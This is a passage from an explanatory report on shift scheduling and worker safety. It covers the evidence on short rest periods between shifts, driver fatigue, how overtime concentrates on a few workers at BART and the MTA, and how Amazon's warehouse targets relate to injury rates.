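Injury risk rises gradually as the rest between shifts gets shorter, and it is already higher at some gaps above the 11-hour limit. In Danish hospital records, Garde and colleagues found that, compared with a gap of 15 to 17 hours, injury risk was 24% higher after a gap of 12 to 14 hours, 32% higher after 9 to 11 hours and 36% higher after 6 to 8 hours. A planner that moves everyone from 10 hours of rest to exactly 11 would comply with the limit but might reduce injury risk only slightly.

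The Finnish study found no link between quick returns and injuries. But only 74 of its roughly 18,700 injuries followed a week with a quick return, which is too few to rule out an increase of the size seen in Denmark. In the Norwegian survey, each extra quick return was associated with 2% more accidents in which workers harmed themselves, but not with more harm to patients.

Vedaa, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *A longitudinal study on the association between quick returns and occupational accidents*, followed 1,692 Norwegian nurses for two years. Nurses who went from more than 35 quick returns a year to fewer reported about a quarter as many accidents that harmed patients as nurses who stayed above 35. Such a large difference probably has other causes too, since a nurse whose roster changes that much may also have moved to a calmer ward.

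The best evidence comes from a randomized trial at Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen, Norway. Djupedal, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Shift Schedule With Fewer Short Daily Rest Periods and Sickness Absence*, assigned 31 units to avoid quick returns (short rest periods between shifts) for six months and 35 to schedule as usual. Absences and last-minute changes kept the first group from eliminating quick returns, but it cut them from 18.0 to 9.1 per worker. The other group had 17.5 per worker.

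Compared with the same months a year earlier, sick leave rose from 3.9 to 4.5 days per worker in the units with fewer quick returns, and from 2.6 to 5.4 days in the others. The second group started unusually low, so part of its increase may have been a return to normal, and the groups ended less than one day apart. However, adjusting for the starting level gave similar results. The English records in the previous section also showed more sickness absence after short rests.

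The effects on sleep were small. In the 2024 paper on the same trial, the share of workers with excessive daytime sleepiness fell from 31% to 19% among those given fewer quick returns and stayed at about 32% among the others. Fewer than half of the original respondents completed the second survey. Scores for work-related fatigue did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the questionnaire asked about momentary bodily sensations rather than lasting tiredness.

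Neither the hospital nor its staff reported extra costs from the new rosters. Djupedal and colleagues estimate that the avoided sick leave among the 344 workers saved society about $213,600 over five months. But workers with fewer quick returns were more likely to call their schedule unfavorable, to find it hard to swap shifts and to say that continuity of care had suffered. Quick returns can put shifts closer together and leave longer stretches of free time, which some people value more than the lost sleep. The researchers therefore advise against banning quick returns completely.

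### Sleepy drivers

Train drivers show a similar pattern to hospital staff. In a Finnish diary study that Vieten and colleagues describe, the risk of severe sleepiness among drivers and traffic controllers was highest on night shifts. It was also higher on morning shifts than on day shifts, and it increased with shift length.

For London's bus drivers, Filtness, Anund and colleagues (2024), in *Bus Driver Fatigue Final Report*, combined a survey with focus groups, interviews with managers and observation on the road. TfL (Transport for London, the city's transport authority) commissioned the work after the trade union Unite raised concerns, and the results first came out in August 2019. About 1,350 people answered the survey. SHP's *TfL must tackle bus driver exhaustion* (2019) gives the main figures:

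- 21% had to fight sleepiness at least two or three times a week.
- 36% had had a close call because of fatigue in the past 12 months.
- 17% had fallen asleep at least once while driving.
- 5% had had at least one accident because of fatigue in the past year.

Drivers who struggle with sleepiness may have been keener to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The figures also don't measure how much of the sleepiness comes from rosters. *Bus driver fatigue* (Maynard, Filtness and colleagues, 2021) lists shift schedules and overtime among the contributing factors, along with too little sleep, family time and other commitments outside work. These causes overlap. According to the London Assembly's *Response to bus driver fatigue report* (2019), low pay leads drivers to work extra hours.

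Drivers can also get less rest than planned. London introduced 20-mile-per-hour speed limits in March 2020, and Unite says in *London bus driver fatigue putting drivers and public at risk* that bus timetables have barely changed since. In the union's April 2026 survey, 53% of drivers said that too little running time forced them to work overtime or finish late several times a week. Unite is campaigning on fatigue, so it is not a neutral pollster, but any late finish shortens a driver's rest if the next shift starts on time. A driver who finishes 40 minutes late, for example, gets 10 hours and 20 minutes of rest instead of the planned 11 hours.

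### Why some studies find little difference

*Effects of nurses' schedule characteristics on fatigue* (Peršolja, 2023) reviewed 21 studies and found mixed results. Several linked fatigue to long shifts, overtime or rotation, but an Italian survey of 232 nurses found no significant difference in general fatigue between those who rotated through nights and those who worked days. Thirteen of the 21 studies were surveys at a single point in time, and the researchers measured fatigue in many ways. One study tested whether core-stability exercises reduced fatigue and did not compare schedules.

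The newest null result comes from a survey of 145 nurses at a hospital in Zagreb, *Self-Reported Fatigue and Fatigue-Attributed Thoughts of Leaving the Current Job* (Filipović, Gabrić and colleagues, 2026). The 81 nurses who rotated between 12-hour day and night shifts differed little from the 57 who worked only mornings in how often they felt tired or exhausted. But 94% of the rotating nurses and 86% of the morning nurses felt tired at least once a week, so the question could not easily reveal a difference. The survey also did not record each nurse's workload, unit or number of night shifts per month. Filipović and colleagues warn that their result does not mean the schedules are equally tiring.

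People also leave schedules they cannot tolerate, which can make a schedule look safer than it is. Epidemiologists call this the healthy-worker effect. Suppose 100 nurses start permanent nights. Sixty sleep well by day and have 90 injuries per 1,000 workers a year, while forty sleep badly and have 200. The average is 134. If 30 of the poor sleepers then leave, the average among the remaining 70 falls to 106, though the night shift is no safer for anyone.

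It may explain a result from Denmark. In *Permanent night work and risk of injuries*, Nabe-Nielsen, Aagaard and colleagues (2026) analyzed 87,185 hospital-treated injuries, at work or elsewhere, among 192,711 hospital employees between 2007 and 2018. After adjustment for age, sex and job, permanent night workers had about the same risk of injury as permanent day workers, although the researchers had expected them to have more injuries than others. People who rotated through day, evening and night shifts had a 37% higher risk than permanent night workers, or 20% higher among nurses alone.

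Rotation itself may be harder on the body, because the body clock never fully adjusts. But by one estimate that Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues cite, only 21% of permanent night workers adjust their body clocks enough to benefit. Tasks may also differ between the groups, and some people choose permanent nights because they tolerate them well. Others choose them for the money or to fit around their families, which could raise the risk. If a hospital put randomly chosen staff on permanent nights because of the Danish figures, injuries could increase.

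### What the models leave out

Fatigue models that use only a roster rely on assumed sleep times. Kim and colleagues' simulation of three day shifts assumes that the nurse goes to bed at 21:45, and it predicts almost no fatigue. The real nurses slept for only 5.4 hours after day shifts, and the same model classified them as fatigued for more than a third of their working time. Even these nurses had favorable circumstances, since most were in their twenties and only 12 of the 273 lived with children. A parent who gets up at night with a baby can sleep much less on the same roster.

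Better sleep habits can close only part of this gap. For one nurse who slept little, Kim and colleagues compared eight days of actual sleep with the best bedtimes the model could find around the same shifts. With those bedtimes, predicted hours of fatigue fell from 64 to 51.5, so about four-fifths remained.

Commuting matters most when the gap between shifts is short. If a nurse has eight hours between shifts and needs one of them to wind down and get ready, a 15-minute commute each way leaves 6.5 hours for sleep. A one-hour commute each way leaves 5. A second job can fill a longer gap entirely, but the first employer's software will still count those hours as rest because it has no record of the other shift.

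People also react differently to the same loss of sleep. Kysnes and colleagues measured two relevant traits, the ability to work and sleep at odd hours and the tendency to become drowsy after losing sleep. A model with average settings gives the same score to a nurse who copes easily with a late shift followed by an early one and a colleague who can barely stay awake driving home afterwards.

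## How overtime gathers on a few people

Employees of Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the San Francisco region's rail system, worked 1,053,761 hours of overtime in the 2023 fiscal year, an average of about four and a half hours a week for each of the 4,484 people on the payroll. But 174 of them worked at least 1,000 hours of overtime each, or about 19 hours a week on top of their normal schedule, according to the BART Office of the Inspector General's *BART Overtime Risks Can be Reduced by Strategic Improvements in Oversight* (2025).

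Overtime concentration is the share of all overtime worked by the few people who work the most. As the ten-worker example showed, the wage bill does not limit this concentration, so who works the extra hours depends on how the employer fills vacant shifts.

### How a vacant shift finds a person

Many vacancies start with an absence. TREC's *Analysis of TriMet Bus Operator Absence Patterns* puts absenteeism among American transit operators above 10%, compared with about 3.5% across all occupations. At BART, some employees can call in sick up to 45 minutes before a shift. Labor agreements also set minimum staffing for certain jobs, so a manager often has to find a replacement even when the work isn't urgent. Many transit agencies cover absences with an extraboard, a pool of operators without fixed runs, but when the pool runs out, someone has to work overtime.

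A manager or a program then contacts people who are qualified and free, in an order set by some rule. *Report of Findings and Recommendations for the Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (Cohen, Litt and colleagues, 2019) describes several such rules at the MTA, New York's transit agency. The Long Island Rail Road offers overtime to train operators and track workers by seniority. At the Metro-North railroad, some unions also use seniority, while others try to share the hours equally. Bridges and Tunnels, the agency that runs the toll crossings, first asks whoever has worked the least overtime. An employer could also message everyone's phone and give the shift to whoever replies first. That suits people who watch their phones and can leave home at once, but not a parent who must first find a babysitter.

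The order matters even when everyone is equally willing. Suppose a depot has 20 drivers, each of whom accepts half of the shifts they are offered. If the depot always calls the most senior driver first, that driver takes half of the vacant shifts, the second takes a quarter and the third an eighth. If each driver accepts with probability $p$, the share of the driver in position $k$ is

$$p(1-p)^{k-1}$$

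With $p = 0.5$, the two most senior drivers, a tenth of the staff, work 75% of the overtime, although they are no more willing to work it than anyone else. Overtime is less concentrated in practice, because the driver at the top of the list is sometimes already at work or has reached a limit.

Calling the driver with the fewest overtime hours first would spread the shifts almost evenly among these 20 drivers. But if only four drivers ever accept, the same rule will split all the overtime among those four, and any two of them will work half of it. Equal offers lead to equal hours only if people accept at similar rates.

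If nobody accepts, some employers can order a worker to stay, often starting with the most junior. A new driver on probation may also be afraid to refuse overtime that is officially optional. The same seniority list can therefore lead to voluntary overtime for senior workers and compulsory overtime for junior ones.

When a shift needs filling, a dispatcher in a hurry usually calls whoever said yes last time, and a program that ranked people by past acceptance would do the same. The people who say yes may also come to include the extra pay in their household budgets. In the 2024 fiscal year, 57 BART employees earned more from overtime than from their regular pay, and 33 of them had also done so the year before. More than half of those 33 were operations foreworkers or senior operations foreworkers. BART generally fills these jobs by promotion, so it cannot quickly bring in others to share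 the work.

### Measuring concentration

In one week, the depot's 20 drivers might work these hours:

| Drivers | Overtime per driver | Total overtime | Length of each driver's week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 hours | 40 hours | 60 hours |
| 4 | 6 hours | 24 hours | 46 hours |
| 4 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 44 hours |
| 10 | none | none | 40 hours |
| All 20 | 4 hours on average | 80 hours | 44 hours on average |

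A manager who sees only the average week of 44 hours has no way of knowing that two drivers worked 60. The simplest measure of concentration is the share worked by the top tenth of staff, here two people:

$$\text{Top-tenth share} = \frac{40}{80} = 50\%$$

If everyone worked the same overtime, this would be 10%.

The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, takes account of everyone's hours. With $n$ people ranked from least to most overtime, and $x_i$ as the hours of the person in position $i$, it is

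$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\,x_i}{n\sum_i x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

It is 0 when everyone works the same amount of overtime and close to 1 when one person in a large group works all of it. For the depot it is 0.67.

Neither the top tenth's share of overtime nor the Gini coefficient shows how many hours people work. Before Christmas and other sales peaks, warehouses may make extra shifts mandatory. If every picker goes from four ten-hour shifts a week to six, they all work 60 hours, but the top tenth still works only 10% of the overtime and the Gini coefficient is 0. It therefore helps to also count the people who work more than a fixed number of hours. Even mandatory shifts can fall unevenly, because a picker with a medical exemption or unused leave may be able to avoid them. Private warehouses rarely publish the payroll data needed to check this.

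The top-tenth share also depends on the period it covers. If a different pair of drivers worked the long hours each week, the depot's share would be 50% every week but only about 10% over a year. It takes a weekly figure to detect the 60-hour weeks and a yearly one to tell whether the same two people keep working them.

BART monitors employees who work 30 or more overtime hours in a two-week pay period, a rate equal to 780 hours a year. In 2023, 174 people worked at least 1,000 overtime hours each and another 158 worked at least 780, for a combined minimum of 297,240 hours. BART's published figures do not give the share of overtime worked by the top tenth of workers.

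| BART overtime | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 1,053,761 | 813,513 |
| Average per person per week | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| People with 780 hours or more | 332 (7.4% of staff) | 173 (3.7% of staff) |
| Smallest possible share they worked | 28% | 19% |
| People with 1,000 hours or more | 174 | 79 |

Paid hours can overstate time at work. Under most of BART's labor agreements, an employee can take a paid day off on a normal workday and then work a regular day off as overtime. Some employees also receive overtime pay for missed breaks. But a yearly total can obscure months when hours were much longer than average.

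### Software, short staffing or seniority

Overtime can gather on a few people without an algorithm. Most BART departments schedule shifts and assign overtime with manual tools. Only the police department has an automated system, Telestaff, which allocates overtime according to the labor agreement. The department is still among the highest users of overtime, largely because it is short of officers.

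Staffing clearly affects overtime at BART. In 2020, a deputy general manager said that paying overtime was cheaper than hiring "in almost every case", according to ABC7 News' *Office of Inspector General finds BART needs to better manage overtime*. BART still increased its staff from 4,158 full-time equivalents in 2023 to 4,292 in 2024. Total overtime fell by 23%, and the number of people working 1,000 or more overtime hours fell by 55%. Among station agents, overtime fell by 47% after BART hired 22 part-timers and moved 33 others from part-time to full-time. Management was still negotiating over work rules, so changes to those rules probably do not explain the drop. But overtime among train control technicians rose by 51% even though BART added seven of them, perhaps because new staff need long training.

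New York's buses show the effect of the rules. The MTA uses one software system, UTS, for crewing and timekeeping in both of its main groups of bus employees, the Department of Buses and MTA Bus Company. Employees of the Department of Buses have negotiated overtime caps, and UTS warns managers when someone is close to one. MTA Bus Company has no caps, and Cohen and colleagues say this lets its workers use seniority to build up overtime. They give no figures for the difference, which comes from the labor agreements rather than the software.

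The highest overtime earners at the time worked at the Long Island Rail Road, which had seniority rules, heavy demand for work, weak management controls and no overtime caps. Some of its rules also entitle employees to pay for more hours than they work, so high earnings there don't always mean long weeks.

In 2019, Bridges and Tunnels had the most automated timekeeping of the MTA agencies and the rule that offers overtime to those with the fewest hours. Yet the MTA's four highest overtime earners in 2025 all worked there, and each received more than $300,000 in overtime, according to Empire Center's *34 MTA workers made 200k in overtime in 2025*. The agency may have changed its rule since 2019, or few people in the top earners' ranks, such as sergeant and lieutenant, may accept the shifts, as with the four willing drivers in the depot. The MTA as a whole spent $367 million more on overtime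 in 2025 than it had budgeted. Newsday reports that fiscal watchdogs blame work rules, while unions blame understaffing.

Both can be right, because short staffing determines how much overtime there is and the calling order determines who works it. Software can apply the order faster and more consistently, and phone alerts may change who hears about a shift first. To measure the software's separate effect, researchers would have to compare similar depots or wards with and without automated allocation, all with the same staffing and seniority rules. None of the audits and studies described here makes that comparison, so they cannot show how much the algorithm itself concentrates overtime.

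### Do long days lead to more collisions?

In *Analysis of Bus Collision and Non-Collision Incidents Using Transit ITS*, Strathman, Wachana and Callas (2010) studied more than 4,600 bus incidents between 2006 and 2009 at TriMet, the transit agency in Portland, Oregon. Just over half were collisions, and most of the rest were passengers' slips and falls. The collision rate per hour generally fell over the first eight hours of a shift, then rose to a peak in the eleventh.

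Traffic may explain part of that rise. A driver who starts at 06:00 and works without a long break is in their eleventh hour of work between 16:00 and 17:00, and TriMet's collision rate was highest around the evening peak.

The researchers also built a statistical model that adjusts for total hours worked, experience, when the shift ends and many other factors. In this model, a driver whose day runs for 11 hours from start to finish has 5.3% more collisions than one whose day runs for 10. Split duties make the day longer, but had no significant effect on collisions beyond that. A longer day was also associated with fewer non-collision incidents, which the researchers did not expect and fatigue would not explain.

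Drivers whose days varied more in length also had more collisions, a pattern that mostly concerns extraboard drivers and people who often trade shifts. Drivers on probation had about 19% more collisions than regular drivers, so a depot that fills vacant shifts by ordering its newest drivers to stay late gives long days to people who already have more collisions.

A larger and more recent study, *Safety Analysis of Transit Bus Collisions and Operator Hours of Service* (Colavito, Blassic and Sharifi, 2025), is less conclusive. It combined data on 90 million working hours from five American agencies with 1,496 serious collisions. The collision rate rose from the sixth hour of a shift to the twelfth, but the rates in those hours did not differ significantly from the average. The rate was higher after a week of 50 to 60 hours, but lower on the day after a shift of 9 to 10 hours or of more than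 12.

The agencies suggested that drivers who work unusually long shifts are often experienced and have fewer collisions, while those working 50 to 60 hours a week may be less experienced. The study did not adjust for experience, so it could not test these explanations. If the drivers on the longest shifts are indeed more experienced, seniority rules make fatigue harder to detect, because they give the longest days to safer drivers. The researchers could also match only 58% of the collisions to a driver's shift. All five agencies agreed that the results were not conclusive enough to act on.

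Colavito and colleagues also describe a 2016 analysis by Metro Transit in Minneapolis–Saint Paul, which found that drivers who regularly worked overtime had a higher risk of collision. Being out of practice, even for a day, also raised the risk. A depot that gives all its spare work to a few drivers may tire them while others lose practice.

Evidence on injuries to the workers themselves is thinner. Long Island Rail Road managers found that injuries among engineering staff, who maintain the tracks, correlated with the number of hours worked in a row. Many track workers had more than 1,000 overtime hours in a year. BART's auditors found no direct correlation between a job's overtime and its injury-related hours. But some jobs are more dangerous than others, and the auditors lacked the data to check whether the injured employees had been working overtime.

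### Compulsory and chosen hours in nursing

For nurses, the evidence on overtime mostly concerns burnout and errors. *The independent and interactive effects of changes in overtime and night shifts* found that nurses whose overtime increased during the COVID-19 pandemic scored worse on all three dimensions of burnout, even after adjustment for burnout before the pandemic. *Association of 12 h shifts and nurses’ job satisfaction, burnout*, a survey in 12 European countries, linked overtime to worse outcomes for nurses regardless of shift length. *The Association of Job Stress, Quality of Sleep* found no significant overall effect of overtime hours on near misses, though nurses who worked more than three hours of overtime a week reported more of them.

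It is less clear whether overtime does more harm when it is mandatory. The European survey's analysis records whether nurses worked overtime but not whether they could have refused. In *Nurse Staffing, Work Hours, Mandatory Overtime, and Turnover in Acute Care Hospitals*, 40% of nurses worked mandatory overtime, and job satisfaction depended on staffing and turnover. Hospitals that are short of nurses are more likely to force them to stay, so a survey cannot easily separate the effect of mandatory overtime from the effect of the shortage.

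Self-scheduling, in which staff choose many of their own shifts, may not reduce overtime. *Changed nursing scheduling for improved safety culture and working conditions* (Kullberg, Bergenmar and Sharp, 2016) compared it with fixed scheduling in inpatient cancer care. According to the summary in *Retaining Healthcare Workers* (De Vries, Lavreysen and colleagues, 2023), staff worked less overtime under fixed scheduling, and managers made more short-notice requests to change shifts under self-scheduling. One possible reason is that self-scheduling leaves gaps in unpopular shifts, which managers then have to call people to fill. The study was small, with 58 nurses and two physicians, and less overtime in total does not mean that staff shared it more evenly.

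Swedish hospitals often use a more cooperative form of scheduling. Staff propose shifts in a program, often with a limited number of vetoes, then adjust them together until every shift has enough people, and a manager approves the result. *Promoting Sustainable Work Hours Through Participatory Scheduling* (Tucker, Epstein and Dahlgren, 2026) compared survey answers from nurses, assistant nurses and care assistants at two hospitals with 90 days of recorded working hours. Staff who felt supported and able to influence their schedules were more satisfied with their hours, but the study found only limited evidence that the way a ward organized the process affected how healthy the schedules were. How often people worked more than 40 hours a week was related to their preference for compressing shifts for longer stretches of leave, and to how far scheduling was a collective effort. Only 29% of those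 invited took part, so the results may not represent everyone on these wards.

### What if workers want the overtime?

Many people choose these hours and would object to losing them. Some BART employees work four ten-hour days because the third day off gives them another chance to work overtime, sometimes at double pay. Unions have also bargained for seniority rules, and a worker who spent 20 years reaching the top of a list may feel they have earned first choice of overtime. Sharing the hours equally would take income from people who rely on it.

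How much weight this deserves depends partly on why people accept overtime. Suppose a worker earns $15 an hour and needs $780 a week. Forty hours bring in $600, and the worker needs eight hours of overtime at time and a half to earn the rest. At $19.50 an hour, forty hours would be enough. If the worker would stop volunteering at that wage, low pay was the main reason for volunteering before. The London Assembly heard that low pay leads to overtime among the city's bus drivers. Low pay explains less at BART, where employees in higher-paid jobs tend to work more overtime.

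People also need to know what they are agreeing to. A phone alert may show one shift and its pay, but not that accepting it will bring the week to 58 hours. The research on night shifts also suggests that feeling fine is not a reliable sign that it is safe to work more. Tucker and colleagues advise managers to identify staff who choose long weeks and warn them of the risks to themselves and their patients.

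Even a fully informed driver cannot consent to the risks of overtime on behalf of passengers, nor can a nurse on behalf of patients. *The effect of full-time culture on quality and safety of care* (2023), a review of earlier research, associates shifts of more than 12 hours and weeks of more than 40 hours with more errors and harm to patients. The transit evidence is too weak to say exactly where a limit for drivers should be, but a driver's willingness to work a 60-hour week is not evidence that it is safe.

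Volunteers for overtime can also hide a staff shortage. As long as someone takes every vacant shift, the service runs and the employer can put off hiring. When one of the volunteers falls ill or retires, colleagues who had always refused overtime may have to work it.

A limit on overtime can still leave drivers some choice. If the depot allowed each driver at most 12 hours of overtime a week, its two busiest drivers would work 52 hours instead of 60, and the top tenth's share of overtime would fall from 50% to 30%. Those two drivers would lose two-fifths of their overtime pay. The other 18 drivers could take the 16 hours a week this freed up, but if none of them wanted the work, the depot would need to hire.

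## How work targets rise with the worker's own speed

In many warehouses and delivery apps, software uses records of how fast people have worked to set how much work the employer asks for in each hour. A limit on working hours does not limit that amount.

A scanner or phone records when a worker finishes each task. Software uses thousands of these records to estimate how long the next task should take. The employer turns the estimate into a target and sets a penalty for missing it, such as a warning or a lost bonus. Workers speed up to avoid the penalty, and their faster times go into the next estimate. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which a target rises because workers met or beat the previous one.

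The records include the time of each task but not how the worker achieved it. In an invented example, a picker works a ten-hour shift with one hour of scheduled breaks and takes 12 seconds per item. In the other nine hours, the picker spends 54 minutes on short pauses to drink, use the toilet or stretch a sore back. That leaves time for 2,430 items, or 270 an hour. The employer sets each week's target at the previous week's rate plus 10 items an hour, and the picker meets it by giving up pauses.

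| Week | Items per hour | Items per shift | Minutes spent picking | Minutes left for pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 2,430 | 486 | 54 |
| 2 | 280 | 2,520 | 504 | 36 |
| 3 | 290 | 2,610 | 522 | 18 |
| 4 | 300 | 2,700 | 540 | 0 |

By the fourth week, the software's estimate of a normal rate is 300 items an hour, although the picker's hands move no faster than before. Any further increase requires the picker to move faster. At 310 an hour, each item can take only 11.6 seconds.

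The employer chooses to add the extra 10, but ranking workers can raise the target without it. If a warehouse warns the slowest 5% of its 100 pickers, five people are at risk every week, however fast the group is. Each of them can escape by speeding up, but that puts someone else in the bottom five. The average also rises when slow workers leave. If 95 pickers work at 280 an hour and five at 200, the average is 276. Replacing those five with pickers who work at 280 raises the average to 280 without anyone speeding up.

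In principle, the estimate would fall if everyone slowed down, but a picker who slows down alone gets the warning. Factory workers on piece rates have long agreed among themselves to hold back output for this reason.

### Rates and idle time at Amazon

The most detailed public account of warehouse targets is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labor (HELP) committee under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 people who had worked at Amazon and obtained 285 documents from the company.

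Three measures track workers' pace and idle time. A worker's rate is the number of items they handle per hour. Workers reported expected rates of up to 350 for putting items on shelves, 450 for picking them and 600 for sealing small packages, which is one every six seconds. Takt time is the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to keep it at 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, and a trip to the toilet or a broken machine raised the average. Unknown idle time is time when the worker is inactive or logged off without a reason the company accepts. One employee explained 48 minutes of it as several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning.

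The order in which tasks arrive also affects the pace. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines carry the shelves to the picker, often one right after another. The picker no longer has to walk long distances but loses the short rest that walking gives the arms and back.

Amazon denies having fixed quotas. In its reply to the committee, it says that it bases its expectations on what each site's workers achieve from week to week, adjusted for factors such as the season, and that the vast majority of workers meet them. This confirms that targets follow recent output, as a ratchet requires, but not that they keep rising. In the internal documents, the picking figure is 282 items an hour in August 2020 and an average of about 266 a year later. These figures are not evidence of a steady rise, and they may not be comparable because it is unclear whether the first was a target or an actual speed.

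Amazon may warn the slowest 5% of workers in each job, and repeated warnings can lead to dismissal, though the company told the committee that this is rare. In October 2020, the automatic warnings went only to people working at less than half the expected rate. If that condition still applies, most pickers are in little danger of being dismissed for slowness, and the pressure on them comes more from managers' coaching and from screens that compare them with colleagues.

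*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes this pressure from the workers' side, drawing on two years of research in Amazon workers' online communities and 16 interviews. In the online discussions, workers said that newly hired pickers were expected to pick just over 200 items an hour, and that the expected rate in peak season was 420. A seasonal increase like this counts as a lasting rise in targets only if some of it remains after the season ends.

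The study also shows that the system measures the direct handling of goods but misses other work, such as bringing empty containers to pickers. A worker who trains new colleagues has to enter a code by hand, or the time looks idle. Some interviewees found out only by chance or from coworkers how managers could tell their speed.

Cheon and Erickson compare workers' tricks for coping with the system to the "work games" sociologist Michael Burawoy saw in a factory. Machine operators there made a game of beating their quotas, which relieved boredom and raised output for the employer. The warehouse workers' tricks likewise tend to keep recorded productivity high, so they can make a target look easier than it is. The interviewees were mostly in their twenties and all came from online groups. Their accounts help explain how people respond to tracking, but not how common each response is.

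Amazon also puts its own games on workers' screens and ties progress in them to how fast people work. The games raised productivity by 20% over time, according to an internal auditing program that a low-level manager showed Senate staff. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not meant to make people work faster.

### What Amazon's internal studies found

In early 2020, the injury rate in Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below its 2019 level. In response to the pandemic, the company had stopped monitoring work rates, paused warnings for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. An internal team called Project Soteria tried to find out which of 42 factors explained the drop, using records on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

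The team concluded that the pause in warnings and the extra time off both reduced injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slow work. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15% for an average full-time employee.

These results fit the idea that pressure causes injuries, but they do not establish it. The pandemic also changed who came to work and what customers ordered. With unlimited leave, a worker could rest a strained wrist at home and never report it. An injury can also lead to a warning, if a picker with a sore shoulder slows down, receives a warning and only later reports the pain.

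Soteria's team asked to keep both policies. According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon's leaders refused and asked for proposals that would not reduce productivity. The team then calculated that the highest picking rate that would leave injury risk unchanged was 341 items an hour instead of 282, provided that the company also made several other changes, including full staffing and an increase of more than 600% in unpaid time off. There is no evidence that Amazon adopted this plan. In scheduling terms, speed had become the objective function and the existing level of injury a constraint, and a scheduler built this way turns every safety improvement into a higher target.

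In a trial of another proposal, pickers at a warehouse in Washington State spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Between April and June 2021, injuries to muscles and joints fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour, then rose above its starting level by the end of the trial. The trial suggests that some safety measures reduce output only slightly, but it does not isolate the effect of pace, because rotation changes the variety of a worker's movements as well as the number of picks.

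The sharpest disagreement came in 2022, when Soteria recommended a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robotic shelf arrived. Amazon asked Core AI, a team of economists, engineers and scientists, to check the analysis. Contrary to Soteria's analysis, Core AI found that people who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers were more "frail", meaning more likely to be injured whatever their pace.

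But injuries also slow people down. One worker told the Senate staff that he had picked 212 items an hour before hurting his shoulder and that, months later, he could manage only 55 an hour. Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time and that some people may have reported injuries after slowing down. It also had no data on targets, so it could not test whether a high target makes people rush.

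Soteria and Core AI faced the same problem because speed and injury affect each other. A trial that introduced the pauses at randomly chosen warehouses could have separated the two effects. Core AI recommended against piloting the pauses, and Amazon dropped the idea.

Another study, Project Elderwand, looked at back injuries among pickers in robotic warehouses around 2021. It put the upper limit for a ten-hour shift at 1,940 picks. Pickers averaged 2,398, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000. Elderwand estimated that enforcing the limit would lower the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%.

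That figure seems to depend on risk falling in exact proportion to picks, because going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is itself a cut of 19.1%. But the same study found that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every additional 100 items. On that basis, the limit would reduce injuries by only about 3% to 4%.

Amazon approved a small trial of software that would enforce the limit with compulsory breaks, and later said the intervention had not worked. A company witness explained that the software could not enforce the limit. The trial was also too small to measure injuries, so it provides little evidence about whether fewer picks would protect people's backs.

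Amazon calls Soteria unsound and points to a Washington State case in which a judge, after six weeks of testimony, ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The ruling survived an appeal. Amazon also reports that OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, agreed in a settlement to withdraw all but one of its ergonomic citations. These outcomes count against the claim that regulators have proved the pace dangerous, but they do not show that it is safe, and a settlement does not establish cause. The documents from 2020 record another reason Amazon's leaders rejected Soteria's first proposals, which was concern about productivity and on-time delivery. The critique of Soteria's methods came two years later.

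### How to read the injury rates

Amazon's strongest argument is that its deliveries have become faster while its US rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. But Amazon says deliveries are faster because it stores goods closer to customers, not because people work harder. If so, delivery speed is a poor measure of a picker's pace, and the trend cannot show whether a faster pace causes injuries.

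Amazon reports that its worldwide recordable incident rate in 2025 was 14% lower than a year earlier and 43% lower than six years earlier. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, finds a much smaller decline in the United States, from 6.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2020 to 6.0 in 2024. Much of the difference comes from the starting year, because rates were unusually low in 2020 and then rose. The Associated Press (2023) reports Amazon's own US figures as 7.6 in 2021 and 6.7 in 2022.

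How Amazon compares with other companies depends on which injuries are counted. The Strategic Organizing Center calls an injury serious if the worker misses work or moves to lighter duties. By that definition, Amazon's US warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2024, and other warehouses had 3.0. The whole gap comes from injuries that moved workers to lighter duties, with 4.9 per 100 workers at Amazon and 1.6 elsewhere. Injuries that caused missed work were rarer at Amazon, at 1.0 per 100 workers compared with at least 1.3 elsewhere.

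An employer that quickly finds lighter tasks for injured people will have more light-duty cases and fewer absences, even if the injuries are the same. Faster reassignment may explain part of the change at Amazon, where the rate of injuries with missed work fell from 2.6 to 1.2 between 2020 and 2024 while the light-duty rate rose from 3.3 to 4.5. It cannot explain why the combined rate is so much higher than elsewhere, but differences in reporting might. Amazon told The Nation (2024) that reporting categories are subjective and that competitors use different codes. The Senate staff suspect underreporting at Amazon itself, because its first-aid clinics often delay sending people to outside doctors. Amazon denies this and says that an OSHA investigation of its records found only small clerical errors.

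The choice of benchmark also matters. Amazon compares its large warehouses with the average for sites with more than 1,000 employees, saying its own have about 1,400. The Strategic Organizing Center objects that Amazon accounts for 79% of employment at sites of that size, so the company is largely comparing itself with itself. An average that excludes Amazon avoids this problem but includes many smaller sites, where the jobs may differ.

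Seasonal peaks offer only limited evidence that a faster pace causes injuries. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of its Prime Day sale in July 2024, up from 770 the week before. But these are counts, and more people work longer hours during a sale. If total hours also rose by a third, the risk per hour did not change. The Strategic Organizing Center cites internal documents in which weekly injury rates, not just counts, were highest during peak seasons. But peaks bring new recruits, understaffing and mandatory overtime as well as a faster pace, and any of these could cause injuries.

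### What robots change

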